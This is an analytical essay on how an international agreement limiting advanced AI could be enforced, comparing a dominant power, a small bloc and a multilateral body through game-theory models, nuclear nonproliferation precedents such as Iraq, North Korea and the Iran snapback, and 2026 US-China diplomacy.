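# Who would enforce an international AI agreement: one dominant power, a small bloc or a multilateral body

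## What does enforcing an AI agreement involve?

In an international AI agreement, governments agree to limit how they and the companies on their territory develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. Calls for such rules grew louder in autumn 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic then asked for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

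No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. As with other treaties, there would be no police force above states to enforce one, so a state that broke it would be punished only if other states were able and willing to punish it.

Enforcement means penalising violations or making them impossible. It is separate from verification, in which states use inspections, records and intelligence to check whether others comply. Even after an inspector discovers a hidden data centre, the government that owns it may keep running it openly.

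Penalizing a violation takes four steps. First, someone must detect it. Second, someone must judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the conduct breaks the rule. Third, someone must decide on a penalty. Fourth, someone must carry it out by stopping shipments, freezing bank accounts or, in the extreme case, bombing the facility involved. Verification covers the first step and supplies the evidence for the second, and the rest is enforcement in the strict sense.

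Different actors can carry out different steps of enforcement. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for violations, and the agency's board of 35 governments judges whether a state has failed to comply. The board can report that state to the UN Security Council, whose members choose the sanctions, if any. Customs officers, banks and navies in many countries then have to apply them, and enforcement can stop at any point where one actor relies on the next.

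A single government can also control most of the steps in enforcement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. The new limits reach overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was not strictly enforcement, because China had broken no AI agreement. But the US government chose and applied the limits without a vote by anyone else, and it could do the same to a state that had broken an agreement.

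A hegemon is one state strong enough to set and enforce rules for others largely by itself. A small bloc is a few states that together hold enough power to enforce a rule on the rest. The US and China acting jointly would be one such bloc, and the US with its chipmaking allies would be another. A multilateral body is an organisation of many states that decides by common procedure, as the UN Security Council does.

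The countries most likely to enforce an AI agreement are also the most likely to break it. The London think tank Chatham House points out that the US outspends China on AI, and that the two together outspend the rest of the world. Whoever enforces an agreement will probably have to police at least one of them.

### When a threat deters

A government tempted to cheat weighs what it would gain against what it expects to lose. Write *d* for the chance that others detect the violation, *q* for the chance that the punishers then act, *P* for the cost of the penalty to the violator, and *G* for the gain from cheating. The threat deters when

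*d × q × P > G*

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the chance of detection is 0.8 and the penalty is 20. If the would-be cheat thinks the punishers will act on a detected violation with probability *q*, its expected loss is 0.8 × *q* × 20, or 16*q*. This exceeds the gain only when *q* is above 0.625. If it puts *q* at one half, its expected loss is 8 and cheating is still worthwhile, even though inspectors catch four violations in five and the penalty is twice the gain.

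Changing one number at a time gives a feel for which of them matter.

| Case | Gain | Detection | Penalty | Chance of action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | above 0.625 |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | above 0.5 |
| Double penalty | 10 | 0.8 | 40 | above 0.3125 |
| Weak detection | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | certain action only breaks even |
| Double gain | 20 | 0.8 | 20 | no chance is high enough |

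Even with perfect inspection, a cheat is deterred only if it believes that punishment is at least as likely as not. Doubling the penalty *P* would seem to help more if the probability of punishment *q* stayed the same, but raising *P* can lower *q*. Heavy penalties usually harm the punisher more too, through lost trade or the risk of war, and every state would prefer that another state bear that harm. A threat is credible only if others expect whoever makes it to find it worth carrying out, so the threat of a large enough penalty may not be credible.

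The formula also assumes that the violator keeps its gain and is punished afterwards. If the punishers act early enough to take away the gain as well, for example by cutting off the chip supply before the forbidden model is finished, the condition becomes *d × q × (P + G) > G*. With the starting numbers, *q* then needs to exceed only about 0.42. This is a fair argument for choosing penalties that stop the project over fines.

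For AI, *G*, the gain from cheating, is the number most likely to make deterrence fail. Chatham House describes the US-China race as one in which the winner gains an advantage no rival could match and defeat seems an existential risk to the loser. A government that believed this might put the gain at 100 instead of 10. If the chance of detection stayed the same, punishment would then have to inflict a loss of more than 125 to deter it, even if punishment were certain to follow detection.

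The dispute over who should enforce an AI agreement is mostly about how likely a detected violation is to be punished, and how severely. The choice of enforcer affects detection less, because a hegemon, a bloc and a multilateral body could all work from much the same satellite images and inspection reports. A hegemon can act fast but may spare its friends or itself. A large organisation can bring more states into a penalty, but only if its members agree to impose one.

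### What the rules might cover, and whom they bind

An agreement could cap training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The natural measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure, placing extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could instead limit who may buy or hold AI chips in quantity, or forbid certain research, such as work on systems that improve themselves without human direction.

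These choices affect the first two steps. Inspectors can count chips without looking at what runs on them. A cap on training runs may require more intrusive checks, and Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Forbidden research is even harder to detect, because a small team can do the early work without a conspicuous building.

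Judging compliance gets harder in the same order. A FLOP ceiling is a number, but two governments can argue for years about whether a project counts as self-improvement research. Chatham House writes, "Enforcement becomes impossible when compliance itself is continually contested." That is about right for a body that needs its members' agreement, but too strong for a hegemon, which can punish on evidence that others dispute.

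The law treats a defector, a state that breaks an agreement it has joined, differently from a non-party, which never joined or has left. A defector has broken a legal duty, so the other members have remedies. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can suspend or end the treaty if the breach is serious enough. This is an odd remedy for an AI agreement, because it frees the other members to race as well. Members can also take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful.

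A state that hasn't joined the agreement can't violate it, because under the same convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Other governments may still refuse to sell that state chips, within the limits of their trade agreements, because they have no duty to supply them. But they break the law if they seize its cargo or freeze its reserves without some other legal ground. The UN Security Council can provide that ground by imposing duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto such a decision.

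A would-be defector can also become a non-party by withdrawing. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice, and a similar clause in an AI treaty would let a state that planned to cheat withdraw lawfully first.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

None of the main international AI arrangements in place or under discussion has an announced penalty for a state that breaks it, and most contain no rule precise enough to break.

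The US and China have gone furthest in talking to each other. They had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported during the Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. By 26 September, the day after the visit ended, both governments had announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. (The White House text has "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

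The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So the channel helps with the first of the four steps at most, and only when a government chooses to report its own incident.

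The channel may still be worth having. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that he saw the summit's crisis-management mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). This supports the channel as a guard against misunderstanding, which is a different purpose from enforcing a limit.

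Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to the far narrower "major military actions". In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military use or a penalty. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

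Trump also told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. These remarks alone would give a judge no rule to apply.

Before the September summit, Chatham House had called discussions on global AI governance a "standstill". Talks have moved since then, but events have not contradicted its more important claim, that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the US and China at present. In its view, the US has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China will not open its laboratories. Neither September's channel nor November's understanding called for such concessions from either government.

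There are more multilateral institutions, but they have no more power to enforce an agreement. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither can order a state to do anything. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further with a legally binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But as Csernatoni (2024) pointed out in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, the convention sets minimum standards and lacks a robust mechanism for reporting on compliance or enforcing it.

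Britain wants to add a political agreement among the large economies. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

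Independent checks would at least put someone other than the developer in charge of detection, but it is less clear what they could establish. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's own AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The compact's announced elements include no penalties, and G20 declarations are not legally binding.

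The plan also depends on the US and China, which would have the most to give up. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs both countries' support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce.

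## Why does punishment tend to fall to a few states?

A state that punishes a violator loses trade and may face retaliation, but every state that wanted the rule to hold benefits, whether or not it helped to punish.

Economists call such a benefit a public good. States that contribute nothing can't be excluded from it, and one state's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. This tempts states to free ride. A state free rides on an AI agreement in the ordinary way when it keeps racing while others hold back. In second-order free riding, a state keeps the rule itself but leaves others the burden of punishing those who break it. Such a government is hard to shame because it has exceeded no limit and can usually find a respectable reason to go on trading with the violator. The other members could punish it for failing to punish, but that is also a burden, and each would again rather leave the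 job to the rest.

### When one state will pay alone

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups often fail to provide themselves with a public good even when every member would gain from it. The exception is a group in which one member gains enough to justify providing the good alone. Game Theory 101's *Hegemonic Provision of Public Goods* explains that a large state usually gains more from a public good than a small one, so the same contribution is smaller relative to its gain.

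Suppose that punishing a violator costs 12, and that one large state gains 15 from the punishment while nine small states gain 3 each. No small state will punish the violator alone, because it would lose 9. The large state will act even if nobody helps, because it still comes out 3 ahead, and each small state then gains its 3 without contributing.

Now keep the total at 42 and change only who gets it.

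| Who gains from the punishment | Fewest states that can cover the cost of 12 | What the payers keep | What each bystander keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state gains 15, nine gain 3 each | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two states gain 9 each, eight gain 3 each | 2 | 3 each, if they split the cost | 3 |
| Ten states gain 4.2 each | 3 | 0.2 each, if they split the cost | 4.2 |

If ten equal states share the same total gain as before, each gains 4.2. Punishment costs more than the 8.4 that two of them gain together, so at least three must share the cost. Those three end up with almost nothing, while the other seven keep their full 4.2 each. Each of the three has some reason to stay, because the remaining two couldn't cover the cost without it. But each also has a reason to wait and see whether one of the other seven will volunteer first.

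The case with two large states is the closest to AI, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. If one of the two is the violator, the other won't punish it alone, because it would gain 9 and lose 12. Two small states would have to join before the group gained more than it lost. The loss is also likely to exceed 12, because a large state can retaliate harder than a small one.

### Hegemonic stability theory and its critics

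The economist Charles Kindleberger applied Olson's reasoning to the Great Depression. He argued that open trade and stable money were public goods, and that nobody supplied them between the wars because Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling. He concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state.

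*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) distinguishes two versions of the theory. Kindleberger's version assumes that all states want the public good and merely fail to contribute to it. The security version drops that assumption, because a state may refuse a deal that would enrich it if the deal would enrich a dangerous rival even more. In this version, the hegemon gets its way partly by enticing other states and partly by compelling them. AI looks more like the security version, because the US and China may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also care which of them leads.

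In the 1970s the theory's proponents predicted that the open world economy would weaken as American dominance faded. The US share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of rich market economies, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970. Yet Webb and Krasner found that trade kept growing faster than output and that the system had not collapsed. This counts against the theory but doesn't quite refute it. The US share levelled off after 1970 and was still 39.8% in 1986, so the theory was never properly tested in a world with no dominant economy.

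The theoretical objections are more fundamental. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent hegemon, which pays for the good and lets others enjoy it, from a coercive one, which makes them contribute. In the example above, a coercive hegemon could punish the violator and then collect 2 from each small state, ending up with 21 instead of 3 and leaving each small state with 1. The small states would still be better off than with no punishment, but not if the charge rose above 3.

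Snidal also showed that the hegemon is replaceable. If the large state's gain shrinks until acting alone is no longer worthwhile, a few mid-sized states may find it worthwhile to share the burden. The outcome can be fairer, and also better overall, because a group takes more of the benefits into account than a lone state, which provides only as much of the public good as suits itself.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* develops a similar idea for economic crises. Several great powers can act as a "group hegemon", but only if they have power, worldwide interests and an institution that shapes how they behave towards each other. For AI, the obvious group is the US and China. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on their cooperation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and the two have so far built little more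 than a channel for warnings.

In *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008), Stone, Slantchev and London called hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited", but they didn't conclude that the distribution of power was unimportant. In their model, the largest state names a coalition and the level of effort each member must make towards a public good. Since nobody can exclude a shirker from a public good, the only way to punish one is to stop producing the good for a while.

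That threat is credible only against a member big enough that the leader would rather stop than carry on without it. A small state knows that the others will go on without it. Nobody would believe a threat to abandon worldwide AI limits because one minor state had cheated, which is a good reason to prefer penalties that hurt the violator and leave the agreement standing.

Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of worlds, holding the other states' combined size at 2 and increasing the leader's from 0.65 to 1. In worlds of many small states, the leader's demands rose from 1.80 to 2.86, but the combined size of the states that went along fell from 0.88 to 0.64. So a stronger hegemon gets more effort from fewer states. If that carries over to AI, an American-led agreement would be strict, but much of the world would stay outside it. The model assumes that every member makes the same effort,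 though a real hegemon could make exceptions for states it needed.

Keohane responded to the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984) by arguing that institutions can keep cooperation going after the hegemon that founded them has declined. Fearon summarises how in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Institutions spread information about who is complying, so reputations form, and their rules make it clearer what counts as a violation. They also link issues and have the same governments negotiate repeatedly, so a government that cheats has more to lose later. This is plausible for trade, where the institutions already existed. But Keohane thought that hegemons had often built them, and no one has yet built an institution for AI with limits to enforce.

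### Cooperation without an enforcer

Keohane drew on a result in game theory that shows how states might police each other without a hegemon or a court. In an AI version of the game, two states choose each round whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, racing pays better whatever the other state does, so both race and both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Repetition changes it, because a state can answer cheating in later rounds. Suppose that each state holds back until it sees the other race, and from then on races for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Write *δ*, the discount factor, for how much a payoff next round is worth today: at 0.5 it is worth half as much, and near 1 almost as much. The totals are:

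*Hold back: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)*

*Cheat: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)*

A state does at least as well by holding back as by cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so the deal holds if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

Punishment can deter cheating even when detection is slow. In Fearon's continuous-time model, a government has reason to comply if its discount rate multiplied by the delay in detecting and answering a violation stays below a limit set by the payoffs. With the payoffs here, that limit is about 0.69, so a government that discounts the future at 10% a year would have reason to comply even if it could cheat unanswered for nearly seven years.

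That calculation probably doesn't hold for AI, because it assumes that retaliation still works when it comes. Fearon notes that retaliation can fail when actions taken now shift the future balance of power, and gives the example of a civil war, where a faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents. Some people fear that a state that cheated on an AI agreement for a year or two would similarly gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

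The model can include this by giving the cheating state *L* instead of 1 in every round after the other state retaliates. The required discount factor is then 2 / (5 − *L*), as long as *L* is below 3.

| What the cheat gets per round after retaliation | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (retaliation wipes out the lead) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | no value is high enough |

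Once a lead is worth as much per round as cooperation, no amount of patience sustains the deal. If the lead is worth more, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a far-sighted government puts more value on a permanent lead. When *L* is 4, for example, cheating beats holding back by 3 if *δ* is 0.5 and by 11 if *δ* is 0.9.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the game above, that is true only if rivals can catch up with a country that cheats. The argument therefore depends on how long an AI lead would last, which nobody has settled. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint makes sense only if each government is confident enough that the other faces limits too. Wagman's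 proposed pact would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. If leads last, brakes are the right thing to ask for, because punishment would have to come before the forbidden system was built, and few states could act that fast.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

The usual advice from this theory is to make governments care more about the future. Fearon's main contribution was to show that this can backfire. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and they rarely want the same one. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more slightly better terms are worth, and the longer each state will hold out for them.

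Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states each wait for the other to give in. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 1 a year under its preferred deal, 0 under its rival's preferred deal and −5 with no deal. The expected delay is then one year at an annual discount rate of 10%, two years at 5% and ten years at 1%. These figures come from the slowest of several possible outcomes. Real negotiators can also compromise, which may shorten the wait, although Fearon shows that it need not.

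His historical example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it shouldn't give up for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but that the Soviets would have to back down first. A government that believes it is winning the AI race could reason the same way.

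In talks among many states, a state that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. France and Germany used that threat against Britain in the 1980s while negotiating Europe's single market. But Fearon notes that the threat works only on states whose participation isn't essential, and an AI agreement needs both the US and China.

Poor prospects for enforcement also affect what governments negotiate. Fearon predicts that governments that expect any deal to collapse will discuss how to make enforcement feasible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi favoured without defining would fit this prediction, though early talks are often vague for more innocent reasons. Serious US-Soviet bargaining came in the early 1960s, over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Each government could easily detect a test by the other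 and respond by resuming its own.

### Does punishment matter much?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues against starting from the assumption, made so far, that states cheat when it benefits them. It says governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and their officials then follow the rules because constantly reassessing whether to comply would waste effort. When states do fall short, the cause is often an ambiguous treaty, a lack of capacity to carry it out or a change in conditions, rather than a decision to cheat. Because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and "of doubtful efficacy", the paper favours resolving disputes, helping states that struggle to comply and making each state's conduct visible to the others.

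Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that no one could verify the general level of compliance, and offered the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. Other scholars treated good compliance as a finding. In reply, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but questioned what it proved. They compared treaties to school orchestras. A school board member counts about as few mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, as in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and may choose ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

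Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut them by 5% holds if a violation brings two rounds of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

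The real cases that Downs and colleagues cite mostly fit their argument. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the number the two countries already had or were building. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments made retaliation against violators close to automatic, though they had used it only once under the old system. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but lacked enforcement, and Japan cheated on it, for example by building the cruiser *Atago* 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but it is a weaker example because Japan had left the treaty before laying the ship down in 1937, so building it was not a violation.

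The evidence is suggestive at best. Fearon objects that Downs and colleagues do not show that leaders were visibly frustrated by weak enforcement and looking for ways to strengthen it, as they should have been if it was keeping them from much better deals. The political scientist Beth Simmons, reviewing later research, called the methods for separating a treaty's effect from states' reasons for joining it "highly imperfect".

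Whether an AI agreement needs punishment depends on what it requires. A duty to report incidents could probably be upheld with the methods that Chayes and Chayes recommend, and a poor country that loses track of who is renting its data centres needs help more than punishment. A cap on the most powerful systems would be deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues mean, because it would require the leading states to stop doing what they most want to do. Nobody would break such a cap by accident, since a secret training run takes planning and a great deal of money. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised and does not need coordinated action by every member. If so, second-order free riding would matter less, provided that the few states willing to act could hurt the violator enough by themselves.

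## What happens when an international body must punish?

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body that would control nuclear energy and punish violators. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all other nuclear activities. The US, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system worked. Punishment would be swift, and the Security Council's permanent members would give up their right to veto it.

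Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

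The plan would probably have failed even without the clause on the veto. Stalin was already building a bomb, and his government did not want foreigners running its mines and did not expect to win votes in a UN full of American allies. But Dean Acheson, the US official who had overseen an earlier draft, thought the clause made agreement even less likely. He later wrote that Moscow could only read it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance against the Soviet Union. He had a point, because only war or the threat of it could have punished the Soviet Union in 1946, and the US could threaten war without a vote.

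Acheson's draft had instead proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own. This safeguard is closer to what game theory calls a grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation for good, than to a court.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The system that governments did build kept the veto. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the IAEA, which compares their declarations with its own measurements and samples. If the two don't match, the agency's director general reports to the Board of Governors.

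A state can stall this first step by refusing to admit inspectors, because the agency cannot force its way in. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the treaty. But the board can find a state non-compliant for blocking inspectors, without proof that it is building a bomb, and did so in this case.

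The International Atomic Energy Agency's board votes by majority, and no member has a veto. The agency's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the board decides what counts as non-compliance, and politics can influence that decision. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, and the board expressed concern without formally finding non-compliance. The board did find Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. Iran had hidden far more, which may justify the different treatment, but South Korea was also an American ally.

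In the UN Security Council, a penalty needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The Council may also do nothing. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council never acted on it.

If the Council does impose sanctions, each government still has to write them into its own law and enforce them. A committee of all fifteen Council members keeps the blacklist and grants exemptions, and often a panel of experts investigates evasion. The panel can name a government that ignores the sanctions, but punishing that government takes another Council decision, which a permanent member can again veto.

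### Iraq: a mandate backed by force

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new UN commission would supervise the disarmament. Most of the near-total trade embargo imposed in August 1990 would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

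The inspectors soon uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it next to buildings that the IAEA had inspected for years. In September 1991 Iraqi troops held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents about the programme. Iraq gave way after the Council demanded the team's release, while American forces were still in the region. By 1998 the inspectors had dismantled what they had found, and the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material.

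No other international body has a better record of disarming an unwilling state. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Soviet Union, in its last months, was cooperating with Washington. An AI agreement could not count on either condition.

The embargo was harder to manage than the inspections. It had no end date, so the US could keep it in place with a single veto. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the US did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. This removed much of Iraq's reason to meet them. Civilians suffered, and other governments lost patience with the embargo. A UN-commissioned inquiry under the former US central banker Paul Volcker later linked more than 2,200 companies to about $1.8 billion in illicit payments to the Iraqi government under the UN's oil-for-food programme.

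Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned only after a unanimous Security Council resolution in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The US and Britain could not win the Council's support for war and invaded anyway. The Council could not use the inspectors' findings to restrain its strongest member, though American investigators later confirmed them, concluding that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

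### North Korea: agreement that came late and then ended

The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April 1993. That year the Council only urged North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT, with China abstaining. When North Korea left in 2003, the Council expressed concern. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test and thirteen and a half years after the board's report.

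For eleven years after that first test, the Council passed one sanctions resolution after another without a vote against. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea tested five more nuclear devices in the same period. The Council had started too late to take away what North Korea had gained by cheating, so it could only increase the penalty. The severity of that penalty depended mostly on China, North Korea's main trading partner, which did not want its neighbour to collapse.

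A panel of up to eight experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals, tracked evasion of the UN sanctions on North Korea, such as oil transfers between ships at sea. Then Russia started buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

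Russia could not end the sanctions in the same way, because they have no expiry date. It had asked for one, so that they too would lapse unless the Council renewed them.

In October 2024 eleven states, including the US, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade between North Korea and Russia, which Russia would have had every reason to obstruct a UN panel from investigating. Russia can't veto the team's reports, but it can dismiss them more easily because the team consists of the US and its allies and close partners. The team also has no UN mandate to demand answers from other governments.

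### Iran and the snapback

From 2006 to 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, with Russia and China voting for all of them. The sanctions restricted arms sales, banned trade in nuclear and missile technology and froze assets. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief from these sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the negotiators arranged for the old ones to return if the Council failed to agree.

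Under the procedure described by UN News (2025), a participant in the Iran nuclear deal notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return automatically. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) calls this a reverse veto, because any permanent member can bring the sanctions back by voting against the draft.

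The US tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members, including Britain and France, said the US was no longer a participant in the deal, and the attempt failed. The procedure was automatic only once the other members accepted that a country had properly started it.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. A draft to continue the relief failed on 19 September. A week later Russia and China proposed an extension, which received four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no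 member had a veto.

The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions came back into force on 27 September 2025. Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October, when the 2015 resolution was due to expire. According to Sedehi, the three countries argue that the Europeans acted in bad faith, since Iran had signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. They also argue that the Europeans had not exhausted the deal's own dispute procedure, which Sedehi says could take up to 50 days. Their third objection is that the Europeans could not invoke the deal against Iran because they had broken their own promises to make sanctions relief work.

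The objection about the dispute procedure is the most awkward for the Europeans, who once used the same argument against Iran. They started the procedure in 2020, but the commission that was supposed to hear the dispute never met. But the Council's resolution itself mentions only a notification and 30 days. International judges have also been reluctant to accept that a party loses its rights because of its own misconduct. The Europeans seem to have the better reading, but no court has ruled on it, and Russia and China could ignore a ruling and keep trading with Iran.

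States have since divided much as JURIST predicted in *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025). European governments restored the sanctions, while Russia and China rejected them. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that the US accuses Russia of breaching the revived arms embargo by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The UN has no working panel to check this accusation.

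The sanctions committee, which the snapback was supposed to revive, barely functions. It decides by consensus, and a proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days. Russia and China, which say the committee does not exist, can therefore block its decisions. In its first nine months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings and could not agree on an update to the blacklist or on eight proposed experts. It did consider and approve 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. The requests are a small sign of compliance, because a government that regarded the sanctions as void would have no reason to ask for an exemption.

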